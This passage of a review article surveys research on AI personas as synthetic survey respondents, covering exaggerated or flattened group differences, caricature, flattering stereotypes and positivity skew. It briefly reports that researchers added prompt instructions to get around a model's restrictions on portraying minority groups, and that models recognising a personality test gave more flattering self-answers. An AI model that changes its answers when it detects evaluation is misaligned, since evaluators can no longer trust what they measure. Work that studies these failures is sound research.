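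Now suppose the real figures are 75% and 60%. Support is then the most likely answer in both parties, so every twin supports the proposal and the 15-point gap disappears. A model that always picks the most likely answer therefore exaggerates the gap when the groups' majorities disagree and erases it when they agree.

### Comparing personas with the survey average

An error of 10 points is hard to judge without comparing it to the error of a simpler method, such as using the same model without a persona. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) made this comparison for American respondents to the World Values Survey, using two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. Both did clearly better than random guessing, but describing the respondent did not consistently improve their answers. It made little difference on most questions and a large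 difference on a few. For groups with few respondents, it sometimes made the match noticeably worse.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave three leading models personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, and income or employment, then compared their answers with those of the real groups in ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada. The surveys covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the personas' answers.

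Suppose three groups of equal size answer yes to a question 62%, 55% and 48% of the time, so that the survey average is 55%. The table compares that average with three invented sets of personas:

| Estimate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 62 | 55 | 48 | – |
| Survey average for every group | 55 | 55 | 55 | 4.7 |
| Personas that exaggerate the gaps | 75 | 60 | 35 | 10.3 |
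| Personas that narrow the gaps | 57 | 55 | 53 | 3.3 |
| Personas with the right gaps but the wrong overall level | 74 | 67 | 60 | 12.0 |

The overall survey average, which is the same for every group, predicts each group's answers better than personas that exaggerate the differences between groups. Personas that understate these differences are more accurate than the average, even though they miss most of the gap between groups.

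If a group's real answer is d points from the average and its persona's answer is c × d points from it, the persona's error is |c − 1| × |d|, while the error from using the average is |d|. So a persona whose overall level is right does worse than the average only if c is above 2 or below 0, meaning it more than doubles the group's distance from the average or puts the group on the wrong side of it.

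The personas in the last row of the table also do worse than the survey average, but for a different reason. They get the gaps between groups exactly right but overstate every group's agreement by 12 points. The comparison is a little unfair because the average comes from the real survey, which someone using personas instead of a survey wouldn't have. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers could shift all the personas' answers by the same amount until their average matched the survey's. That would reduce the error in the last row to 0, but the personas that exaggerate the gaps would still be off by 9.8 points.

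However, a wrong overall level can't fully explain the result. Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and adding the same number of points to every group's answer would leave those differences unchanged. So a health department that has a recent national survey and wants to know what people without a degree think may do better using the national figure than asking personas of such people.

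### Gaps that are too narrow or too wide

According to Ratto, the models erased real differences between groups on some questions about access to services and other aspects of daily life, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions.

These errors can cancel out when they are averaged. Suppose 40% of people without work and 20% of people with work say they couldn't get a dentist's appointment, but the figure is 30% for both groups of personas. On a political question, the same two groups of people differ by 14 points and their personas differ by 40. The average gap across the two questions is 17 points for people and 20 for personas, so the averages nearly match even though the personas are badly wrong on both questions.

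The three models also distorted groups in different ways, sometimes even for the same group on the same question. A researcher who used only one model would not see these differences.

Results for political party show the same inconsistency. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested three families of models on three American surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in people's. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, with two parties of equal size, the share of variation that party explains is the square of the gap between the parties, so a 20-point gap explains 4% and a 50-point gap explains 25%. The personas' party gaps on such a question would be roughly 1.6 to 2.8 times the real ones.

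Party also links the personas' opinions on different issues too strongly. Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among personas as among people. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found something similar when they compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Real people are often less consistent. Someone who wants lower taxes, for example, may also want stricter gun laws.

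Adding variety isn't enough to correct this. When Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, asked for diverse answers or gave the personas backstories, the correlations weakened because the answers became more random. When they repeated the questions to personas running on the model Qwen, the answers were only 33–59% as stable as those of people questioned ten days apart.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found the opposite error in a system called THESEUS, whose results for every party were too close to an even split. The system's average error was 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic ones doing badly.

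The overall figure can be more accurate than all three party figures because the errors partly cancel out. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans disapprove of a president, and the personas give 77% and 23%. The personas are off by 13 points for each party, but if the parties are the same size, the real and simulated overall figures are both 50%. A poll of personas can therefore come close to a national result and still be of little use for learning what Republicans think.

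### Why disadvantaged groups fare worse

Across all the questions, Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, people with lower incomes, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

Sampling error in the surveys could create some of this pattern. A poll of 1,500 Americans might include 180 Black respondents, and on an evenly divided question, chance alone would typically put their answers about 3 percentage points away from those of all Black Americans. For a group with only 20 respondents, the gap would typically be about 9 points. Even perfect personas would therefore seem less accurate for groups with fewer respondents.

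But chance can't explain the largest errors. In Verasight's first report, the error for Black respondents was as large as 15 points on disapproval of Donald Trump, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Futurism adds that the model, GPT-4o-mini, greatly exaggerated their disapproval. People with little education or low incomes are also not a small group in either the United States or Canada.

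A more likely cause is that these groups have written less of the text that models are trained on, and other people have written much of the text about them. A model can learn from news reports that Black Americans tend to disapprove of Trump, but such reports contain less about the minority who don't. Its training text may also include little about what it's like to look for a doctor while out of work. This would fit Ratto's finding that models miss differences in access to services, where disadvantaged people's answers are likely to stand out most.

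Post-training may make this worse. When Verasight switched to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, it had to add instructions to get around the model's restrictions on generating attitudes for minority groups (Morris and Leff 2026, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*). Morris and Leff don't report whether the restrictions still affected the model's answers.

### Which questions personas get nearly right

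Morris and Leff asked 2,000 American adults questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. They wrote a persona for each respondent, giving the person's age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology, party and 2024 vote, and had GPT-5.2 answer every question as that persona. They compared the two sets of answers on the 52 questions that allowed only one answer, which had 305 answer options in total.

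The average error was 14.5 percentage points per option, which is large given that the questions had about six options each and a typical option drew only about 17% of the answers. This is equivalent to a total variation distance of about 0.43, meaning that about 43 of every 100 persona answers would have to change to match the groups' distribution. The error per option was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4.

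Individual questions differed far more than that:

| Question | Average error per option (points) |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism is working for the average American | 3.4 |
| Interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| Whether customer service is getting better or worse | 27 |
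| Whether workers who know AI face less risk of losing their jobs | 29 |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones | 33 |

According to Morris and Leff, personas succeed only when the model has information about how different groups think about the subject and opinions divide along lines that the persona describes. Questions about protests and capitalism meet both conditions, because the news constantly covers what Democrats and Republicans think about them and each persona included a party and a vote. But age, race and party reveal little about whether a particular person has had poor medical care.

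The theme park question suggests that the second condition can matter more than familiarity. Pollsters don't routinely ask about Trump Land, so the model is unlikely to have learned the result from earlier polls, but it could work out most of the answers from how each persona had voted. Personas can also get familiar questions wrong. When Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, asked whether most undocumented immigrants should get legal status or be deported, a well-known partisan dispute, the personas were off by 11.3 points.

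GPT-5.2 did much worse on questions that let respondents tick several answers, and Morris and Leff left those questions out of their averages. The personas never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had ticked.

Morris and Leff also found that the personas tended to choose popular answers too rarely and unpopular ones too often. For each extra 10 points of support among people, an answer gained only 8.2 points among personas. Morris and Leff think the model spreads its answers too evenly when it is uncertain, which seems to conflict with the near-universal answers Pew found among personas.

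But personas that all agree with one another could produce the same figure. Suppose every question has two answers, and 80% of people choose one of them. The personas unanimously choose the majority's answer on three questions out of four and the minority's on the fourth. Averaged over the questions, 75% of personas choose the answer that 80% of people chose, and 25% choose the answer that 20% chose. Each 10-point increase in the share of people choosing an answer then corresponds to an average increase of 8.3 points among personas, although the personas never disagree with one another. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to look at the spread of the personas' answers on each question.

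Personas do best on voting and presidential approval. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 on voting intentions for Congress, although it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Election forecasts can be checked against the actual result instead of a human survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the winning margin in 14 races. Synthetic data, which required no interviews, did somewhat worse than averages of real polls on the same day, with a typical error (root mean square) of 8.3 points compared with 6.4.

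Some evidence from outside voting is also favourable. *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that models predicted survey responses almost as accurately as random forests, a standard statistical method, even though only the random forests had learned from real survey answers. Accuracy varied between demographic groups and, as with Ziaei's national personas, high accuracy doesn't guarantee the right spread of answers.

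Larger samples and more recent models haven't solved the problem. When Verasight increased the number of THESEUS personas from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had come from chance, ten times as many personas would have cut it by about two-thirds. Morris and colleagues tried GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, each person's turnout history, and their real opinion of Trump's tariffs. The added opinions helped the model match individuals but did not reliably improve the totals.

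Of the four versions, the one that came closest on voting intentions for Congress, within 1 point, was the least accurate on approval of Trump. A pollster who adjusted the personas to match the last election could therefore make them less accurate on questions whose answers are not yet known.

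## Do personas talk like members of a group or like an outsider's picture of it?

Survey percentages show little about how a persona talks. For example, they don't show whether it brings up impaired vision when asked about immigration, as GPT-4 did. Survey answers and free text may even err in opposite directions. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models answering closed questions mostly make groups look more alike than they are, whereas studies of free text have mostly found personas that dwell on their group's identity.

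### Members, outsiders and models

Wang and colleagues test this most directly, and their argument starts from training data. A web page seldom records its author's race, gender or disability, and when a text does name an identity, the author may well be describing someone else. So a model told to speak as a blind person draws on text both by and about blind people. The result may be misportrayal, where the persona speaks as outsiders imagine the group. Members of a group and outsiders can disagree about important things. For example, many autistic people want accommodation and less stigma, while relatives and carers who speak for them may call for medical treatment.

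Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) also gave 100 answers each per identity when prompted to speak from that identity's perspective.

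One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America. A second set asked for political opinions on topics where members of different groups tend to disagree. A third set, used only for race and gender, asked for judgments such as whether a message was offensive. The researchers removed explicit identity words from the answers, then used six measures, based on wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale, to see whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

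For each group, the question about life in America gave 24 comparisons, from six measures on each of four models. The personas were significantly closer to the outsiders than to the group's members in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, they were closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people.

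Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders mention these groups' identities more often than members do. White Americans rarely mention being White, and other people write a great deal about non-binary and blind people.

The pattern didn't appear in the judgment tasks, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers. Many of the 16 identities also weren't consistently misportrayed. The result of 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six measures scored the same texts. In many cases the members' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly, so a persona being closer to one set may not mean much. The best-supported cases are non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whose personas resembled outsiders on both kinds of question.

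As a partial remedy, the researchers replaced the label with a name. Authors' names often appear with their writing, so "You are Darnell Pierre" might get a model to draw on text by Black men more reliably than "a Black man" does. Names usually brought the answers of Black male and female personas closer to those of real members, though not for Black men on one of the small models. Names helped less for White personas, and they can't indicate that someone is blind.

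### Why members of a group start to sound alike

All four models also showed flattening, meaning that their answers varied less than people's did, on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Non-binary personas kept describing how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they".

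Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards likely answers at the expense of variety. That explanation is doubtful. In training, a model pays a penalty equal to −log of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70% of texts continue a sentence with one word and 30% with another. If the model gives the first word probability q, its average penalty is

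−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. So this training rewards a 70/30 split, and a model that always chose the common word would do very badly.

Post-training is a more likely cause. The base model that Ziaei tested gave answers that varied too much, and they became too uniform only after post-training. Wang and colleagues suspect that post-training also made the GPT models' answers flat. One of their small models gave flat answers even though it had learned from data without moralising answers, but it had still been trained to follow instructions.

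The training text may also show only part of what a group's members talk about. People who mention being non-binary online are often writing about gender when they do, so even a perfect imitation of such posts would bring up gender too often.

Raising the temperature didn't make GPT-4's answers as varied in meaning as people's. At 1.4 its wording was as varied, but only because it was writing nonsense. How the model is prompted may matter more. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of simulated website users, open-ended answers were more varied and closer to real ones when a single persona stood for the whole population than when the model played each participant separately.

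Flattening also affects some groups more than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words, such as stories and self-introductions, about American men and women of four ethnic groups. They measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.04 between women and men. The study had no human texts for comparison, so it doesn't show how varied the texts about each group should have been.

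### When the label becomes the explanation

Wang and colleagues' third objection, which would apply even to an accurate persona, is that identity prompts essentialise, meaning that they treat an identity as a fixed trait that explains what someone says. "Speak as a Black woman" gives a model only one fact about a person, so anything distinctive in the answer has to come from that fact. Asked to comment on a friend's post about moving to a new planet, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

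Some designers use demographic personas only to get a wider range of ideas, for example when looking for ways a new app could do harm. Wang and colleagues tested whether this requires demographic personas. They compared personas based on race, gender, age or disability with personas based on politics, personality type, star sign or a few random facts, such as owning a cat called George. On all four models, some non-demographic personas produced at least as wide a range of answers as the demographic ones. Random facts usually did best, although one of the three measures may favour them because the models tended to repeat those facts in their answers.

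This shows that demographic labels aren't needed for variety, but it doesn't test whether those labels make readers see groups as more different than they are. Nor does it help a researcher who wants to know what Black women think, because personas defined by other traits, such as owning a cat, can't stand in for them. Adding detail to a persona may not prevent flattening either. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) attributes flattening to treating identity as a fixed attribute, when one person behaves differently in different settings. A nurse may be blunt with colleagues and gentle with patients, and a longer description of her won't capture that if the persona speaks the same way to both.

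### Measuring caricature

In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed a way to detect caricature in free text. They define it as text that can be told apart from the default and that also exaggerates what is typical of the persona. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate 100 texts of each of three kinds: the persona on a topic, an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and the persona with no topic.
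2. Train a classifier to tell the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's, and test it on texts it hasn't seen. If it does no better than chance (50%), the persona isn't a caricature and the test stops.
3. Find the words that distinguish the persona with no topic from the unspecified person on the topic, and the reverse. Represent each word by a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Subtract the average of the m topic words, tⱼ, from the average of the k persona words, pᵢ:

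   V = (1/k) Σ pᵢ − (1/m) Σ tⱼ

4. For each set S of n texts, average the cosine between each text's vector and V. The cosine is higher the more a text leans towards the persona's words:

   c(S) = (1/n) Σ cos(Sᵢ, V)

5. Rescale the result for the persona on the topic:

   exaggeration = [c(persona on topic) − c(person on topic)] / [c(persona, no topic) − c(person on topic)]

A score of 0 means the persona's texts are no closer to its typical words than the unspecified person's texts are. A score of 1 means they are as close as the texts the persona produces when given no topic.

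Suppose a model plays a fisherman giving advice on laptops. When given no topic, the fisherman talks about nets and tides, and the average cosine is 0.5. An unspecified person giving advice on laptops talks about batteries and screens, and the average cosine is −0.3. If the fisherman's laptop advice averages 0.1, his score is (0.1 + 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5, so the advice falls halfway between the two. If it averages −0.22, his score is only 0.1.

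Cheng and colleagues applied this to GPT-4, now an old model, with 15 personas in two settings, an online forum and an interview. The classifier distinguished every persona from the default. In the forum, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and low for men and women. When asked to post about computers and electronics, the non-binary personas mostly wrote about identity.

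Broad topics such as health led to more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. Perhaps a broad topic gives the model so little to discuss that it relies on the persona instead. Uncontroversial topics also led to more caricature than controversial ones, so a persona that sounds sensible about abortion law may be caricatured when it talks about relationships.

The score uses no human data, and an unspecified "person" may be a poor guide to what a topic calls for. A real fisherman might well want a laptop that survives salt water, and saying so would raise his score. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. When given no topic, GPT-4's "woman" persona praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet the scores for women were among the lowest.

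Caricature can also have effects beyond a single text. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed caricatured personas in simulated social networks to find which parts of a political persona make the simulated users so partisan.

### Stereotypes that sound like praise

Most of these portrayals aren't insulting. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions covering five ethnic groups and three genders, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that were significantly more common in one group's descriptions than in those of White people, men or both.

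Black women's personas stood out for words such as "strength", "resilience" and "crown". Asian women's personas were described as "petite" and "delicate", and Latina women's as "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Non-binary personas talked about "norms" and "expectations". White personas stood out mainly for plain physical words such as "blue", "blond" and "freckles", and none of the groups' top words was negative.

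Human writers in the study used a broader range of words from a list of stereotypes about Black people. The models used only the words that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", but used them more often than the human writers did. A filter for insults would miss this pattern, and training against insults may even have encouraged it.

Even praise can do harm, and Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health. People who expect a woman to be resilient may be slower to notice when she needs help or to change what she has to endure. Praise can also single a group out. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, which suggests that independence in a woman is worth remarking on.

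These words persisted in later models. For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day was like and which values guided their decisions. In May 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions while playing personas matched to the participants. Each model played four personas per participant, ranging from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

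The personas' most distinctive words included "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic people, "abuela" (grandmother). Real participants of every race mostly wrote about work, family, time and things they liked. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas' answers had an average sentiment of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for real Hispanic participants. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias" because the flattering tone makes the stereotype harder to see.

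They also measured how much answers differed in meaning within each group. These are the results for personas that knew only their race:

| Group | Personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The printed formula can't give values much above 1 for groups of this size, so the researchers probably doubled the scale, which wouldn't affect the comparison. Some of the gap between personas and people is unsurprising, because the personas had no age or job to write about. But the White personas also lacked these details and still varied far more than the others.

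One weakness of this comparison is that the prompts told the models which race to be, whereas the questions for human participants didn't mention race. A Black woman might mention her race more often if the question began "As a Black woman", so part of the difference probably comes from the prompt. The prompt is less likely to explain all of it, since racial words remained prominent even when it also gave a job, an age and a relationship status. Some of the human texts in *Marked Personas* also came from people asked to imagine being Black or White and describe themselves, much as the models were, and the models' texts still contained more stereotypes.

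### How personas describe their own group

Stereotypes can also show in how abstract a text's language is. "He is punctual" is more abstract than "he arrived at five to nine" because it describes a trait rather than a single event. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language when someone's behaviour fits a stereotype, and more concrete language when it doesn't. They also expect people to describe their own group less abstractly than outsiders would.

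Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested six open models for both effects. The models wrote short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who isn't, and a German with an unrelated trait. The models did this as a plain assistant and as 11 personas, such as a conservative, a socialist and a millennial.

The assistants' texts were about equally abstract whether or not the trait fitted the stereotype. On a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), they averaged 3.06 for the Llama models and 2.92 for the Qwen models in both cases, and the personas' texts scored about the same. A millennial persona also described millennials in much the same way as personas from other generations did.

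Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were stereotyped. That conclusion is too strong, because the psychological theory concerns a difference in how people describe stereotypical and other behaviour, and the models showed almost no such difference. A model may write in general terms about everything. The result for millennials is more useful. The models changed their wording and some of their content with the persona, but they didn't shift to an insider's way of writing when the persona described its own generation.

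### Telling real differences from exaggeration

An obvious objection to much of this research is that groups do differ, so a persona that talks like a typical member may be accurate. A blind woman asked what it is like to be blind will talk about her sight. *CoMPosT* allows for this by treating a distinctive persona as a caricature only if it also exaggerates. People also sometimes confirm stereotypes about themselves. Sommerauer and colleagues collected 710 examples from an online discussion where people named a stereotype that was true of them. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, the words that set the Asian participants apart from the White ones included "math" and "anime", though with 26 Asian participants, one or two enthusiasts could account for a word.

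*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) cites research finding that many stereotypes are somewhat accurate, but that those about national character are the least accurate. Even an accurate stereotype can produce bad personas if every persona in a group fits it. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2% of people worldwide, so giving every Irish persona red hair would reflect a real difference but misrepresent about 90% of the group.

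Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used a formula that measures exaggeration of a real difference. If A and B are the real averages of two groups, the model's estimate for the first group is

A + γ(A − B)

where γ (gamma) is 0 if the estimate is right and positive if the model pushes the group further from the other one. They applied it to American political parties and found that models exaggerated the parties' positions, and did so more than people who were guessing those positions.

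The same formula works for themes in free text. Suppose 30% of one group's self-descriptions mention religion and 20% of another's do, while personas of the first group mention it 45% of the time. Then 45 = 30 + γ × 10, so γ is 1.5. This could mean that the model exaggerates the difference between the groups, or that it brings up religion too often for everyone. We can tell which by looking at the second group's personas. If they mention religion 5% of the time, the model has widened the real gap of 10 points to 40. If they mention it 35% of the time, the gap is still 10, and the model has only raised the overall level.

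If the two real groups don't differ, no value of γ can produce a gap, so any difference between their personas is invented. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compares patterns in personas with human data and classifies them as preserved, exaggerated, weakened, reversed or introduced. The last category covers these invented differences.

Invention is easiest to detect where groups have little reason to differ. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what the images brought to mind. Other participants guessed what members of various groups would say. Two small models did both tasks, the first of them as personas. The researchers then had a model guess, from the words alone, which of two groups each answer came from or was meant to represent. The table gives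 the percentage it got right for people and for GPT-4o mini, where 50% is chance:

| Groups | People's own answers | People's guesses about groups | Personas' answers | Model's guesses about groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3 | 65.0 | 50.5 | 90.4 |
| Women and men | 53.8 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 84.9 |
| City and country people | 50.8 | 74.9 | 55.6 | 95.4 |
| Morning and night people | 51.9 | 78.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
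| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 99.9 |

People's own answers revealed almost nothing about their group. People overstated the differences between groups when guessing, and the model overstated them far more. The model's personas did better, with Republican and Democratic personas as hard to tell apart as real Republicans and Democrats, although the personas' answers varied much less overall. Extroverts and introverts were the main exception.

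This is the reverse of what Wedgwood and colleagues found with national surveys, where three of four models did better at predicting a person's answers than at playing that person. A model's training data probably includes a good deal about how religious Egyptians are, and nothing about what Republicans see in a particular inkblot. When asked to predict what they see, the model seems to make up a difference because the question implies there is one.

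The near-chance results for people warrant some caution, because the model sorted the answers using only the associations it already had with each group. It would probably have missed any difference between Republicans and Democrats that no stereotype covers. A classifier trained on half of the human answers and tested on the other half could find such differences, and researchers could then check whether the personas show them too.

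## Why do personas slide towards agreeable and model-typical views?

Suppose a model plays a retired miner who is still bitter that his pit closed. The model could make him too positive about the world, so that he praises the town's community spirit and hardly mentions the boarded-up shops. It could make him too virtuous, so that he claims never to have lost his temper with the managers, or too agreeable, so that he drops his grievance as soon as an interviewer questions it. It could also give him the model's own politics, so that he favours a carbon tax. The term "positivity skew" covers the first three errors but not the political one. Any of these errors can occur without the others.

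### How raters' preferences can reach every persona

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its prediction serves as a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to where it started. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

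where r(y) is the reward and β sets how strongly the model holds on to its old probabilities. Raters tend to prefer pleasant, balanced and harmless answers. If the reward takes no account of who is supposed to be speaking, training will favour such answers from every persona.

Suppose that before post-training the miner gives a hopeful answer 20% of the time and a bitter one otherwise, while a cheerful nurse gives a hopeful answer 80% of the time. If the reward multiplies the odds of a hopeful answer by 8, the miner becomes hopeful 67% of the time and the nurse 97%. The miner changes much more than the nurse, and the gap between them halves from 60 percentage points to 30.

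Real training is less uniform than this. Raters may also reward a model for staying in character, which would favour the miner's bitter answers. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the general preference carries over to personas.

### Cheerful life stories and simulated votes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, studied what happens when a model also writes the persona's life story. They began with census data on age, sex, race and state. They then generated about a million personas by having six open models add facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists, open-ended details such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, or a free description of the person.

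The more the models wrote, the more positive the personas became on an automatic measure of tone. In the descriptions of Floridians, words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were prominent and hardship was largely missing. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, those based on census data alone came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election, while those it described freely gave every state to the Democrats. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted left in the same way, although the model's training data probably included the real results. Personas with more model-written detail also increasingly preferred an expensive, eco-friendly car to a cheaper, less eco-friendly one.

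Li and colleagues suggest that the personas' positive and emotional tone skewed the answers. A simpler possibility is that the models, which filled in some personas' political affiliation themselves, made too many of them Democrats. That would produce a Democratic landslide even if every persona voted as a real person with the same description would. Comparing the invented affiliations with those of real voters would show how much of the skew arises when the personas are written. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right, so the direction depends on the model.

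Models can also describe other people too positively. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) found that ChatGPT gave people overly desirable personality scores when it judged them from their writing, and tentatively linked this to training on human feedback.

### Flattering answers about oneself

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias with a 100-item test of the Big Five personality traits. Most people would like to score high on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low on neuroticism.

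The researchers gave models between one and 20 questions at a time, starting a new session for each batch. A single question gives little sign of a personality test, but given five, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognise the test more than 90% of the time. As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the flattering end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

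A model that tends to agree with any statement could produce some of this shift, because agreeing with "I am always prepared" raises a conscientiousness score. Salecha and colleagues therefore reversed every item by adding a negation, so that agreeing would lower the score. The flattering shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations but didn't disappear. The tendency to agree doesn't fully explain the fall. If it did, wording every item positively should have made the shift larger than in the usual mixed test, but it made no significant difference.

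*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives scores for later models on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
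| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 |

GPT-5 rated itself about 1.6 human standard deviations more conscientious than the average person, but no more extraverted.

These scores are for the default voice, so they show only where a persona starts. A persona of a disorganised, anxious person has to move furthest from that default. People also flatter themselves on such tests, and a faithful persona should do so to the same degree. To reduce the effect of self-flattery, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with the two statements in each pair matched to be about equally desirable.

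### Villains who shout instead of scheming

A persona sometimes has to be unpleasant to be faithful. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A model judge looked for inconsistencies with each character's traits and graded their severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

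where D is the sum of these grades, Dₘ is the worst of them and T is the number of times the character spoke.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Under the formula, the gap between paragons and villains equals the effect of making a single lapse one grade more severe. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty begins with ordinary selfishness. That matters for moral discussions, which rarely require a villain but often require someone who puts their own interests first, such as a fisherman who exceeds his quota for the money.

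In one scene, a queen who is a master manipulator tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool", and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a quieter contest in which they test each other for weaknesses.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation, but their data only partly support this. The judge marked models down heavily for deceitful and selfish villains. However, the average penalty was higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), and safety training has no obvious reason to discourage loyalty. Scheming may simply be harder to write than courage, and testing base models or human writers on the same scenes would help separate these explanations.

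### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a model with its own base version is a more direct test. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, did this for three models, using 59 Pew questions about economics. The models answered in their own words as interviewees, either with no stated identity or as a member of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. A model judge then matched their replies to the survey's options. In a separate test, the models predicted the group's distribution of answers directly. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, where lower is better and dividing the answers equally between the options would score 0.271:

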